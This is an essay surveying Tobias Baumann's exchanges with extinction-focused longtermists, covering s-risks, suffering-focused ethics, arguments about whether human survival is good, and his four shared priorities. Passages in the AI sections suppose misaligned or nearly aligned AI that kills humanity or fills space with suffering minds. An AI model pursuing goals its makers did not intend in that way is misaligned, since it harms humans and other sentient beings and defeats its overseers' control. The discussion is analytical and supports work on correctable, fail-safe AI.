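# Tobias Baumann's debates with extinction-focused longtermists and "Common ground for longtermists"

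## The two groups of longtermists and Baumann's place among them

Longtermism is the view that the value of our actions depends mostly on their effects on the very long-term future. Longtermists disagree about what to prioritize. Some put human survival first, because humanity could then have a very long and very good future. Others put avoiding vast suffering first, and may doubt that survival is worth much by itself. Both groups work within effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways to help others.

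Tobias Baumann, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a small research organisation, belongs to the second group. He wrote in *Common ground for longtermists* (2020) that the difference "has sometimes led to tensions" between effective altruists, especially over the value of work whose only effect is to reduce the risk of extinction.

### What both groups accept

Baumann put himself at about 80% in favour of longtermism in a podcast interview, the Sentience Institute's *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on moral circle expansion* (2021). He split the view into a moral claim and an empirical one. He finds the moral claim obvious, that a being who lives in 2100 matters as much as one who lives now. His doubts are about the empirical claim that people today can do more good by trying to shape the far future than by helping those already alive.

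The case for longtermism starts with the size of the future, which could last billions of years and, if humanity spreads into space, could hold far more sentient beings (beings that can feel) than exist today. But Baumann pointed out that the far future is hard to predict, and that people alive now may be best placed to solve today's problems. He added that a larger future also has more people shaping it, so each person's influence shrinks as the stakes grow. He compared this to animal advocacy in Switzerland and the United States. More animals are at stake in the United States, but more people compete for influence there, and the two effects could cancel out.

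For that reason, Baumann thinks a strong case for longtermism usually also needs the assumption that our time has unusual influence over the future. The most discussed reason it might is lock-in, an event that fixes values or power structures for a very long time. His examples were the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly), a takeover by a global totalitarian government, and human extinction, which locks in an empty universe. Extinction therefore fits into Baumann's argument for caring about the far future. He and the extinction-focused longtermists can agree that it would be permanent but disagree about how bad it would be compared with a future full of suffering.

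### Extinction, existential risk and s-risk

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. Existential risk, or x-risk, is a broader term, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined to cover both the end of intelligent life that began on Earth and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". For example, a permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people were still alive. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, also treats the two terms as closely related but distinct.

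People in this debate often blur existential risk and extinction risk. Baumann's 2020 essay describes existential risks as early extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and effective altruists commonly say "x-risk versus s-risk" when they mean extinction versus suffering. A forum user, MichaelA, objected to that habit in a public question-and-answer session with Baumann. MichaelA suggested that, since many permanent dystopias would also contain astronomical suffering, it may be more useful to compare s-risks with extinction risks, or with the other existential risks. The distinction matters because a person who cares about existential risk can work entirely on dictatorships rather than extinction.

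A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has existed on Earth. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, gives this definition and a second one, the risk of suffering that is large relative to expected future suffering. The second definition sets a higher threshold for someone who already expects a terrible future, while the first sets the same threshold for optimists and pessimists. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) still describes s-risks by their astronomical scale, although Baumann has conceded that a single threshold hides large differences in severity.

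Baumann gives varied examples of s-risks. A very capable AI might simulate people to study human psychology or to predict what humans would do in a conflict, and the simulated people might be able to suffer. A cruel dictator might gain lasting control of the world. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, which would spread wild animal suffering even if AI played no part.

How do s-risks relate to existential risks? Baumann answered in the FAQ with a table of four futures.

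| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **X-risk** | Uncontrolled AI | Empty universe |
| **Not an x-risk** | Suffering subroutines | Utopian future |

Uncontrolled AI is both an existential risk and a suffering risk, since it could end humanity's prospects and also create huge numbers of suffering minds. A utopian future is neither kind of risk, while an empty universe is only an existential catastrophe, because nobody is left to suffer.

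"Suffering subroutines" is the least familiar entry. A subroutine is a part of a computer program that performs one job for the larger whole. Some parts of future artificial minds might themselves be sentient, and might suffer while they do useful work. A civilisation could flourish while relying on such processes, much as people today eat well by relying on factory farming. Suffering subroutines would not curtail that civilisation's potential in the ordinary sense, so Baumann classifies them as an s-risk only.

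The two groups disagree most sharply about the top right cell, the empty universe. People who put survival first see it as a loss that hardly anything else can match, while those who put suffering first may see it as much less bad than either cell on the left.

Baumann also offers a second reading, in which what counts as humanity's "potential" depends on one's values. To someone who thinks a future in space is worth having only if it contains no severe suffering, a civilisation that runs on suffering subroutines has already lost its potential. For that person, every s-risk is an x-risk by definition, and the bottom left cell of the table is empty.

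Baumann sets out both readings in the FAQ without choosing between them, and the choice matters less than it may seem to. The second reading counts all work on s-risks as work on existential risk, but whoever adopts it still has to decide whether it is more urgent to prevent an empty universe or a universe of suffering subroutines. It also won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share the values behind it. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, could conclude that a civilisation with some suffering subroutines and a great deal of joy had fulfilled its potential quite well.

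By September 2020 Baumann had come to suspect that "x-risk vs s-risk" was "perhaps a false dichotomy", despite having written a lot about s-risks. He thought there were many more ways to improve the long-term future than those two labels cover.

### How much suffering-focused views differ among themselves

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give priority to reducing suffering. In the FAQ, Baumann contrasts it with views such as classical utilitarianism, on which the goods of a utopian future can outweigh s-risks. Writers in this debate call these views upside-focused. People who hold them still want to prevent s-risks, but they think it more important that humanity has a large future. A suffering-focused person can also value a flourishing future, but gives it lower priority than reducing suffering.

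The strictest suffering-focused view is negative utilitarianism, on which only reducing suffering counts. In the question-and-answer session *AMA*, Baumann (2020) complained that people still equate all suffering-focused views with this one. He said that most are less extreme and fit much better with ordinary moral intuitions.

Lexical views, which are a step less strict, hold that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it, but that milder suffering can be worth accepting. Sebastian Schwiecker, who took part in the session, had seen Baumann and his co-founder Magnus Vinding express something like this view in a Facebook poll. Asked how many days of extreme happiness would make up for one day of drowning in lava, both had answered that no amount would. Schwiecker found this very strange and pointed out that people trade suffering for happiness all the time, for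 instance when they drink and expect a hangover.

Baumann replied that a lexical view need not involve an abrupt break. Someone can believe that happiness could outweigh a minute in the lava but never a day. He thought he would probably have voted differently if the poll had been about a minute. He also stressed that the poll concerned a trade within his own life. Many people who would accept some pain for their own later pleasure still feel that one person's pleasure can't make up for another's pain.

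Other views in this family concern the creation of lives. According to the procreative asymmetry, it is bad to create a being who will suffer, but there is no duty to create a being who will be happy. Baumann told the Sentience Institute that many vegans seem to reason this way. They are glad that their diet leads to fewer farm animals, and they don't campaign for new farms full of happy ones. This is at most weak evidence that they accept the asymmetry, since they may doubt that the animals on such farms would stay happy. A related view is that happiness matters only to the extent that some existing being wants it.

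The suffering-focused group also includes views that a moral philosopher might not think of as suffering-focused. Prioritarians give extra weight to those who are worst off, and can otherwise be fairly conventional utilitarians. Pluralists recognise several values. In a footnote to the 2020 essay, Baumann allows that someone could value preserving humanity for its own sake and still give first priority to suffering. Such a person is suffering-focused and against extinction, which is one reason not to see the dispute as one between people who want humanity to continue and people who don't.

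Schwiecker had also asked whether one needs a view like the one in the poll to put s-risks first. Baumann said no, because "a finite but relatively high 'trade ratio' between happiness and suffering can be enough". Suppose someone would accept one day of agony for a thousand days of great happiness, but not for fewer. They hold neither the strict nor the lexical view, since they think enough happiness can outweigh agony. At that ratio, a future with a modest share of agony could still be bad, and preventing the worst futures could still come first, depending partly on how much suffering and happiness the future is likely to hold.

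The variety of suffering-focused views also matters for the objection that they have absurd consequences. Jonas Vollmer, another effective altruist in the session, pointed out that on some of these views, a happy person with a small chance of severe suffering later in life would be better off dead. He found that highly implausible, and gave more credence to other views because of it. Baumann accepted that some suffering-focused views have this consequence and mostly agreed that it is a problem, at least when taken to extremes. He replied that others avoid it, including views built on people's preferences and views that accept the procreative asymmetry. He thought suffering-focused effective altruists were to blame for part of the confusion, because they had often promoted the variants that don't avoid it.

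This is a good answer for the family of views as a whole, but it doesn't help defend the strictest ones. It also makes the case for prioritizing s-risks depend much more on guesses about what the future will be like. Someone with a moderate trade ratio needs to estimate how much happiness a flourishing future would hold before putting s-risks ahead of it, while a strict negative utilitarian doesn't.

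It is unclear how many people hold such views. Vinding cited two surveys as evidence that they are common, though he called this evidence weak. In a small online survey by Brian Tomasik, a writer on suffering reduction, more than 40 percent of respondents said they would not accept burning for one minute at the end of their lives, no matter how many extra years of happy, youthful life they got in return. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from technology, roughly a third of respondents chose "minimize suffering" as the goal of a future civilisation, making it the most popular answer. Vinding called Tomasik's sample unrepresentative. Tomasik's question was also about a trade within one life, and Baumann had just warned against applying intuitions about such trades to trades between people. A reader of the 2020 essay asked in the comments what share of effective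 altruists lean towards suffering-focused ethics, but nobody there gave a figure.

### Baumann's work and its dates

Baumann came to these views early. In the 2020 session he said that he had encountered arguments for suffering-focused ethics "from the start", through German-speaking effective altruists around the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Foundational Research Institute. A year later he named the Swiss group as his first contact and said he may simply have picked up the view from them. He thinks such disagreements come down largely to intuition. People have moved between the two groups in both directions. By his account, Vinding started out closer to classical utilitarianism, while some people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, another organisation that works on s-risks, began with more of a suffering focus and moved towards reducing extinction risk.

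Baumann has worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and done research on cooperative AI at University College London, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page. He and Vinding founded the Center in 2020. Vinding writes in *About* that he decided to leave it in 2026 for independent research. In its *Strategic Plan*, the Center commits to cooperating with people who have other priorities and maintains that the suffering-focused perspective "merits priority in its own right".

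Baumann published the FAQ on his website on 13 September 2017. "Common ground for longtermists", which proposes four priorities that both groups could share, followed on 29 July 2020, and the question-and-answer session opened on 6 September 2020. In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, published on 29 January 2021, Baumann (2021) turned to practical work and again urged people to look for common ground with other value systems. The Sentience Institute interview came out on 23 June 2021.

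Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst: How to Prevent a Moral Catastrophe* appeared in 2022. In *New book on s-risks*, he said he had written it mainly for longtermist effective altruists because he felt they somewhat neglected preventing s-risks. Its middle part discusses in turn whether we should focus on the long-term future, on reducing suffering and on worst-case outcomes.

Two interviews followed in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, dated 2 March, covered, among other topics, whether reducing suffering in the far future is hopelessly difficult. The Center for Reducing Suffering announced the other, a conversation on the Sentientism Podcast about ethics and s-risks, on its *Podcasts* page on 5 December.

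Baumann has no known essay or book on these questions from 2024 to 2026. He was still on the Center for Reducing Suffering's team in late 2025, but the new essays the Center listed that year were by Vinding and Teo Ajantaival. At the end of 2025, Baumann and Vinding took questions in a public call about the organisation's work, approach and priorities, according to the Center's *Meet CRS Event Recording* page. His latest known written argument on the dispute is four years old, and the essay on common ground is more than six years old.

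The gap matters most for Baumann's remarks on AI. In June 2021 he told the Sentience Institute that recent successes such as the language model GPT-3 were not much of a sign of general intelligence, and that he was sceptical of strong claims that transformative AI would arrive very soon. Those remarks are a poor guide to his views on AI today.

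## Whether preventing extinction is good on a suffering-focused view

Someone with a moderate trade ratio has to combine that ratio with a guess about the future to judge whether human survival is good. In the FAQ, Baumann does this with a test he credits to David Althaus, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

The normative suffering-to-happiness ratio, or NSR, is how much weight a person gives to a unit of suffering relative to a unit of happiness. The expected suffering-to-happiness ratio, or ESR, is how much suffering a person expects in the future relative to happiness. Multiplying the two gives the weighted suffering for each unit of happiness. Below 1, the future looks good to that person, and above 1 it looks bad. Here are three people with invented numbers:

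| | NSR | ESR | Product | The future looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | good |
| Ben | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | bad |
| Cara | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | bad |

Ann and Ben both expect a hundred units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and disagree only about values. Cara shares Ann's values but is far more pessimistic. Baumann expects people like Ann to focus on preventing extinction, and finds a focus on s-risks more plausible for people like Ben and Cara.

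There is no agreed unit for happiness or suffering, so an NSR of 10 means little until someone specifies which pains and pleasures they are comparing. The test also doesn't work for negative utilitarians or people with lexical views, because they have no finite NSR. Some of Baumann's texts also invert the ratio. In the 2020 question-and-answer session, he described an "E-ratio" of happiness to suffering, so pessimists have a low one. Ann's ESR of 0.01 would be an E-ratio of 100, and she would have to divide by it.

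In a footnote to *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) wrote that asking how much happiness and suffering the future contains nudges people towards preventing extinction as the default. He would rather ask how much suffering extra resources can prevent, or how much happiness they can add. Suppose a classical utilitarian expects the future to contain 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and a donation could either add one unit of happiness or prevent two units of suffering. They should prevent the suffering, even though they think the future is very good.

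The totals still matter when the alternative is preventing extinction. If the same donation could cut extinction risk by half a percentage point, it would be worth about five units, because it would protect a share of the whole future. So the test can help someone judge whether survival is good, but not whether working on survival is the best use of their money.

### Is the disagreement about values or facts?

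In September 2020, Pablo Stafforini asked Baumann how much of the split between longtermists comes from moral disagreement about suffering and happiness, and how much comes from factual disagreement about the size of the risks.

Baumann answered that factual and moral disagreements both matter, but guessed that the moral ones matter more. He said that many people who prioritize suffering accept some of the arguments for optimism, though not the claim that happiness will exceed suffering by a million to one. He thought that someone with his own factual beliefs and the values of Will MacAskill, a philosopher and prominent longtermist, would probably not make s-risks a top priority.

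Jonas Vollmer put even more weight on values. Most of the suffering-focused effective altruists he knew agreed there is a small chance that AI-powered space colonisation will produce futures highly optimised for happiness. On many moral views, such futures would be so valuable that even a small chance of them dominates the expected value of the future. He also thought people generally expect the typical future to be much better than the present, though probably not nearly as good as it could be.

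If Vollmer is right, more evidence about the typical future won't bring the groups much closer to agreement. But this was his impression of the people he knew, and neither he nor Baumann had a survey to cite. MichaelA suggested another possible cause, that people who prioritize s-risks may also care more about animals. That disagreement would be partly factual, about which animals are sentient, and partly moral, about how much they count. Another participant asked what research could resolve the factual disagreements, and nobody replied.

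### Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for survival

The most detailed case that survival is good even on many pessimists' views is Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They assumed that welfare adds up across beings and that creating a happy being is good. They focused on futures in which humans or their successors colonise space, since those would contain nearly all the beings who might ever live.

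They began by extrapolating from today's world, but the result was inconclusive because it depended on a technical choice that few people have strong views about. Their model gave a positive value for space colonisation if they weighted animals by their number of neurons, and a negative value if they used the square root of that number. The square root narrows the gap between large and small brains, so the suffering of vast numbers of small wild animals counts for more.

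Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is therefore about what future agents will want. They compare those agents' wishes for the world with the wishes we would have after learning more and reflecting carefully. The two could match, be unrelated, or be opposed. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think opposition is by far the least likely. An AI that wants only paperclips, for example, has no particular dislike of flourishing life. They expect future agents to devote far more resources to deliberately creating happiness than to deliberately creating misery.

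Suffering-focused critics have replied that most suffering can occur without anyone wanting it. People built factory farms to get cheap meat, and the animals' suffering was a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects could outweigh the intended good, and that some of the most discussed s-risks are side effects. The critics add that civilisations which last and spread will tend to value expansion for its own sake, so even thoughtful successors may accept a lot of suffering in order to expand. The prospect of much more happiness also won't reassure someone with a very high NSR.

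I think the argument about intentions works for people like Ann and fails for people like Ben.

 Brauner and Grosse-Holz largely accept this limit: they conclude that space colonisation has negative expected value only on relatively strong suffering-focused views.

### Could our descendants decide for us?

Perhaps we needn't settle now whether preventing extinction is good. If humanity survives, wiser descendants could decide not to colonise space, whereas extinction would permanently remove that choice. This argument from option value seems to give even a pessimist a reason to keep humanity going.

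Brauner and Grosse-Holz find it weak and illustrate why with made-up numbers. Suppose we are unsure whether careful reflection would lead us to a suffering-focused view or a balanced one, and whether good or indifferent agents will control the future.

| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Suffering-focused view** | -100 | -10 |
| **Balanced view** | -5 | 100 |

If reflection favours the suffering-focused view, good agents would call off colonisation, which changes their outcome from -10 to 0. Indifferent agents would carry on, so their outcome stays at -100. If all four cells are equally likely, the expected value rises only from -3.75 to -1.25. The option to stop helps least where the future is worst, because people who could stop for moral reasons would probably have avoided the worst outcomes anyway.

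Critics of the case for survival accept this point and add that settlements in distant parts of space would find it hard to coordinate on stopping, even if many came to regret expanding. Option value is larger for someone whose doubts are mostly moral and who trusts future people to reflect well, and close to zero for someone who mainly fears that nobody well-meaning will be in charge.

### What happens if humans are gone

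If humans went extinct, another civilisation might colonise the space they left, so the alternative to a human future may not be the empty universe assumed so far. In the first footnote to "Common ground for longtermists", Baumann concedes that preventing extinction can be good even from a purely suffering-focused perspective if aliens with worse values would otherwise take our place.

Suppose a suffering-focused person values human survival at -10. Suppose also that extinction has a 50% chance of leading to an alien future worth -30 and otherwise leaves an empty universe worth 0. Extinction then has an expected value of -15, so survival is better by 5 even though the person thinks survival is bad.

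In general, extinction is worse than survival only if the alien future is worse than the human one by a factor of more than one divided by its probability. At a probability of 50%, it must be more than twice as bad, and at 10%, more than ten times as bad. Aliens might also arrive much later and reach less of space. If that halved the damage in the example, the value of extinction would be -7.5, and survival would be worse by 2.5.

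Brauner and Grosse-Holz think aliens are likely to be worse than humans, because our considered values probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain. Several people who read their draft disagreed and expected their own considered values not to depend on anything specifically human. Critics point out that we have only one technological civilisation to generalise from, and that its record includes both widening moral concern and factory farming. If humans survived, the two civilisations might also meet and fight, which could be worse than either having space to itself. Baumann's concession is logically sound, but nobody knows enough about aliens to give it much weight.

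A related argument is that humans could relieve suffering that already exists. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote David Pearce, a negative utilitarian philosopher, who notes that only humans or their successors could phase out the cruelties of nature. They apply this idea to the rest of the universe with a calculation they describe as wild guesses. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about, in which case a quarter of altruistic resources would go to relieving what is bad. They also assume that future agents spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones. In expectation, spending to relieve suffering would then equal about 5% of altruistic spending, and spending that creates suffering would equal 2.5%, so humanity would relieve twice as much as it caused.

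The answer depends heavily on the ratio of 40 to 1. One critic thought that no ratio above 10 to 1 could be justified, because well-meaning people may spread suffering along with life. The break-even ratio is about 20 to 1, and at 10 to 1 humanity would create more than twice as much suffering as it relieved. The calculation also leaves out new suffering that future agents cause as a side effect of pursuing their own interests, which is the critics' main worry.

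They make a similar point about wild animals on Earth. Humans might one day help them, but might also take wildlife to other planets or simulate it. Even a one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife adds one more Earth's worth of wildlife in expectation.

### Side effects on peace and stability

Nobody can reduce extinction risk without affecting other things too. People who work on extinction try to prevent nuclear wars and pandemics, which are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz worry that the survivors of such a catastrophe would have worse values, or would develop dangerous technology in an arms race. They estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing these lesser catastrophes is about half that of preventing extinction. Efforts to prevent extinction also often encourage countries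 to cooperate, which should make war and other causes of terrible futures less likely.

In the same footnote, Baumann also concedes that work on nuclear war or biosecurity might improve global political stability, which is plausibly valuable from a suffering-focused perspective too.

This argument is less speculative than the one about aliens, since it relies on familiar effects of war and disaster. A suffering-focused person could still have two doubts. If they want more cooperation between countries, they could work on that directly. A catastrophe that set civilisation back might also make space colonisation less likely, which they could count as a benefit. Brian Tomasik, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz also quote, became less hopeful about this kind of work for negative utilitarians. He had come to think that some threats, such as malicious biotechnology, carry a real risk of complete extinction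 relative to their risk of causing only chaos and conflict, so preventing them does more to keep space colonisation possible than he had assumed.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are fairly close to their critics on the strictest suffering-focused views, despite their paper's title. They think targeted work against extinction probably looks "somewhat unexciting or neutral" for someone who is strongly suffering-focused, has unusual values and doesn't expect to change their mind. They suggest that people with very suffering-focused views would do better to improve the future in other ways. The remaining dispute is mostly about people with more moderate views.

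### Why AI is different

Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Lukas Gloor, a suffering-focused researcher, who tentatively judges that preventing extinction does more harm than good. He thinks the harm from making a future in space more likely outweighs the benefits of stability and better values. But he makes an exception for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

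A pandemic that killed everyone might leave an empty universe, whereas a misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably go on to colonise space and might fill it with suffering minds. Preventing the AI outcome could therefore reduce both extinction risk and s-risk.

On a suffering-focused view, alignment that almost succeeds could be worse than alignment that fails completely. An AI whose goals don't involve minds might create few of them, while a failed attempt to build an AI that makes happy minds might produce one that creates as many minds as possible, in conditions that make some of them miserable. Suffering-focused writers therefore tend to favour alignment work that guards against the worst failures, such as work on keeping AI systems open to correction.

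The distinction can change a person's verdict. One member of a team that set out to argue against Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought there was only a 30% chance that reducing extinction risk would be good if it changed nothing else. He thought there was a 75% chance that actual efforts to prevent extinction, taken together, are good, largely because they include AI alignment.

### Why doubt about survival doesn't justify causing extinction

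When a participant in the 2020 session asked about common misconceptions, Baumann named the belief that suffering-focused views have dangerous implications, for example that people who think survival might be bad should try to end the world. He said that these implications don't follow, and referred readers to Vinding for the details.

In "Common ground for longtermists", Baumann calls preventing extinction a shared interest of many value systems and denies that such work is "uncooperative". In the FAQ, he says that suffering-focused altruists might help others reduce extinction risk, both to cooperate with them and because their own moral views could be wrong. Both reasons count much more strongly against causing extinction than for helping to prevent it.

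Critics of Brauner and Grosse-Holz also reject trying to cause extinction. Violence in the name of reducing suffering would discredit the cause, probably for a long time. A failed attempt could also leave a damaged and more brutal civilisation, which is one of the outcomes suffering-focused people most want to avoid. And common sense weighs heavily against extreme acts based on uncertain arguments. These objections don't oblige anyone to work on preventing extinction. A person can leave that work to others and try to improve the future humanity will have if it survives.

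These reasons are practical, so a strict negative utilitarian still has to accept that, if the only options were a painless end to all life and a future with any suffering in it, the painless end would be better. Less strict views allow more objections to extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in comments on the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen's paper *The weight of suffering*, separates voluntary extinction, in which everyone decides not to have children, from violent destruction. Violent destruction would involve murder and violations of rights, which many views count as bad in themselves. The Center also notes that someone with a lexical view can still want humanity to survive, for instance because they expect humans to abolish the biological basis of suffering soon.

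Mogensen returned to extinction in an interview on 3 December 2025 with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Qureshi and Wiblin presented the interview. Mogensen said that people who doubt that extinction would be bad mostly worry about what humans do to animals. He thought this worry depends on present trends continuing, and pointed out that humanity turned against slavery fairly suddenly after accepting it for most of its history.

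It is also unclear whether humans harm wild animals overall. Humans destroy habitats and so reduce the number of wild animals, which is bad for animal welfare only if those animals' lives are generally worth living. Mogensen sees good reason to doubt that they are. If their lives contain more suffering than happiness, and we simply add up welfare, then the reduction in their numbers counts in favour of human survival.

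He concluded that we should probably still regard extinction as very bad, though with somewhat less certainty than before. He also stressed that it matters how humans die out. He said these arguments could at most support voluntary extinction, whereas an asteroid strike would also kill a large share of wild animals, and an AI that turned the world into paperclip factories would destroy all life on Earth.

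## The case for cooperation in "Common ground for longtermists"

Longtermists disagree about how good human survival is, but nearly all of them want the future to go well if humanity survives. Baumann's essay of 29 July 2020 starts from that agreement. He argued that some work would make a surviving civilisation better by the standards of both groups, and that people overlook this work when they discuss only their differences. He warned that movements often fail through infighting because people easily split into rival tribes.

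MaxRa, a reader of the essay, guessed that the tensions may arise because the two groups see each other as competitors for effective altruism's limited resources. MaxRa added that people like to ask negative utilitarians whether they would painlessly kill everyone in their sleep, which can give the impression that the groups are working against each other.

Baumann acknowledged that others had already recommended cooperation between value systems and suggested improving the future on the assumption that humanity survives. He added a list of four priorities that almost all longtermists could share, though he didn't present it as complete.

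### The four priorities

Baumann first discusses promoting better values, since the values of future decision-makers will largely determine how they use their power. He thinks longtermists broadly agree that people should be impartially altruistic, care about all sentient beings (including animals and possibly artificial minds), and consider those who will live in the future. These views are common among effective altruists but rare elsewhere. Suffering-focused people have reason to spread them because a society that cares about artificial minds is less likely to rely on suffering subroutines. Upside-focused people also have reason to spread them, since a society that ignores such minds is unlikely to make many of them happy.

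Baumann next argues for compromise instead of conflict. A war between great powers could bring down civilisation or even kill everyone. He also considers conflict a key risk factor for s-risks. Rivals might, for example, threaten to cause suffering to get their way. He wants people and states to get better at finding outcomes they all prefer, and technology may help. Cultured meat, grown from animal cells, could spare animals without anyone having to change their diet.

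Baumann uses "foresight and prudence" to mean that careful moral reflection should guide civilisation, rather than blind economic forces or Darwinian competition. He thinks people should find out what could go wrong with a powerful technology before rushing to build it. His main example is the safety and governance of transformative AI, which both groups want because misaligned AI is an existential risk and an s-risk. His other example is technology for settling space, which some people think could increase extinction risks and s-risks. He also includes research on which futures are plausible and which problems to work on first.

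Finally, Baumann wants a political system that works well and that dangerous people can't easily capture. Totalitarian regimes have so far been temporary and confined to part of the world, but a stable global dictatorship may become possible. Such a regime could prevent a flourishing future, and nobody could stop a cruel ruler from causing vast suffering. Baumann is particularly worried about leaders with malevolent personality traits, a subject he had written about with David Althaus. He admits it is unclear how much anyone can do to improve politics.

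Michael Aird, who posts on the forum as MichaelA, commented that the two groups may agree on what to do even more than they agree on what they want. For example, better politics might reduce both the risk of extinction and the suffering in futures that an upside-focused person would call good overall, so each group could support it for its own reasons.

The essay makes a good case that both groups would gain from progress on all four priorities. But Baumann doesn't estimate how much progress a given amount of work would produce, and he explicitly sets that question aside for efforts to change people's values. A longtermist could accept his argument and still do more good, by their own standards, by working on something that isn't on the list.

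### Why preventing extinction is not on the list

The four priorities do not include work whose only effect is to prevent extinction. In his second footnote, Baumann explains that people with some suffering-focused views may not share the wider interest in preventing extinction. He wanted a list that they could support too.

In the same footnote, he denies that such work is "uncooperative". His omission of it therefore isn't a criticism of the people who do it, but he doesn't count it among the shared priorities either. Many people have reason to welcome work such as building refuges to keep a few people alive through a catastrophe, but some suffering-focused people have no reason to join it. Preventing nuclear war is different because it also serves the goal of avoiding conflict.

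### Specialists or shared projects?

Aird questioned whether everyone should aim for a future that is good from many moral perspectives. He suggested that a portfolio approach, in which different people work for different values, might serve all those perspectives better. Some people could focus on extinction risk and others on fail-safe AI, meaning AI that avoids the worst outcomes even when something goes wrong. If they halved both risks, both groups might prefer that to having everyone work against totalitarianism.

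Some invented numbers show when he would be right:

| | Extinction risk | S-risk |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After specialists work on each risk | 5% | 5% |
| After a modest shared project | 7% | 7% |
| After a very effective shared project | 4% | 4% |

Both groups should prefer the specialists to the modest shared project, because the risk each cares about most falls to 5% instead of 7%, but they should prefer the very effective shared project to the specialists. Whether specialising is better depends on how much people gain by it and how much a single project can do for two goals.

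The table leaves out one way the specialists could undermine each other's work. Suppose the s-risk figures apply only if humanity survives. Then reducing extinction risk slightly raises the overall chance of an s-risk. With extinction risk at 10%, the s-risk specialists bring that chance down from 9% to 4.5%. When the other specialists cut extinction risk to 5%, it rises to 4.75%. The suffering-focused group loses a quarter of a percentage point, which is small next to the 4.5 points it gained. The loss would be larger for someone who thinks even a typical surviving future is bad.

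People don't have to specialise in the risk they care about most. Aird imagined a suffering-focused person working to prevent extinction while someone with other values works on fail-safe AI, as a kind of moral trade. Suppose the first person is a virologist and the second a programmer. Each achieves one unit of progress working on their own cause, but three if they swap. Both causes then do better, as long as each person can trust the other to keep working.

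Baumann replied that he had meant his proposal to include the portfolio approach. He agreed that specialisation, comparative advantage and perhaps sheer motivation can justify work that mainly serves one set of values. Aird then described his own comment as "just long-winded agreement". He added that motivation is part of comparative advantage, though skills, credentials and contacts can sometimes matter more.

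This makes Baumann's proposal easier to accept but less useful as a guide to action. Someone who works only on extinction could be following it, as long as other people serve other values. The proposal still rules out ignoring how one's work affects what others care about.

### What shorter AI forecasts change

In the same exchange, Baumann said that a key question is how precisely people today can influence the far future. If no lock-in or transformative technology is coming soon, the best approach may be to nudge society in broadly positive directions, because the future is too chaotic for more specific efforts. A fail-safe mechanism designed a century too early may not fit the AI systems people eventually build, whereas a habit of compromise between countries could still be useful. Baumann was unsure whether this argument is right.

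Recent forecasts suggest that transformative technology is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the member who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance that AI could replace the best AI researchers before 2029. The group changed its forecasts mainly because of evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development at Anthropic.

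If they are right, Baumann's condition for relying on broad improvements doesn't hold. Specific work on AI has less time to go wrong, and some broad work would take too long to produce results. A campaign to change society's values over two generations would finish long after AI had begun to shape the future.

The four priorities would still matter, but their order would change. AI safety and governance would become more urgent, and so would preventing anyone from using AI to gain permanent power. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This plan would combine prudence with compromise between rivals, and both groups of longtermists have reason to want it.

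### Whose values are better?

People argued about spreading values long before 2020. In two 2013 essays listed on the EA Forum's *Moral advocacy* page, Brian Tomasik argued that spreading values is often more important than reducing extinction risk, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued against moral advocacy. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), Baumann gave two reasons for moral advocacy. Advocates might have a lasting influence on society or whatever succeeds it, and they might inspire more people to work on the issues they care about.

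Anthis (2018), a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, sided with Tomasik in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*. Anthis thought that persuading people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, known as moral circle expansion, was a better priority than reducing extinction risk through AI alignment. Anthis thanked Baumann for feedback on the draft.

One reader objected that people with very different values could make the same argument. If values are about to lock in, Christians should hurry to save the universe from sin, libertarians to protect property rights, and nationalists to make sure everyone respects the flag. If they all did, they would spend a lot on propaganda that mostly cancelled out. Opposing sides might do better to agree to spend the money on malaria nets. The reader felt that preventing extinction was different, but couldn't say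 exactly why.

Anthis had argued in the post that moral circle expansion isn't especially uncooperative, because few people are deeply attached to a small moral circle and many are happy to change their minds about animals. Anthis conceded that more people would oppose including insects, and still more would oppose including simple computer programs. AI alignment has opponents too, so a project can meet some opposition and still be worth doing.

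This is a reasonable defence of advocacy for animals, but a weaker one of advocacy for artificial minds, which may matter most in the long run. Baumann shows that longtermists mostly share the values on his list, but this does not mean that the people they want to persuade share them. For example, a nationalist who loses influence as those values spread has not agreed to that change.

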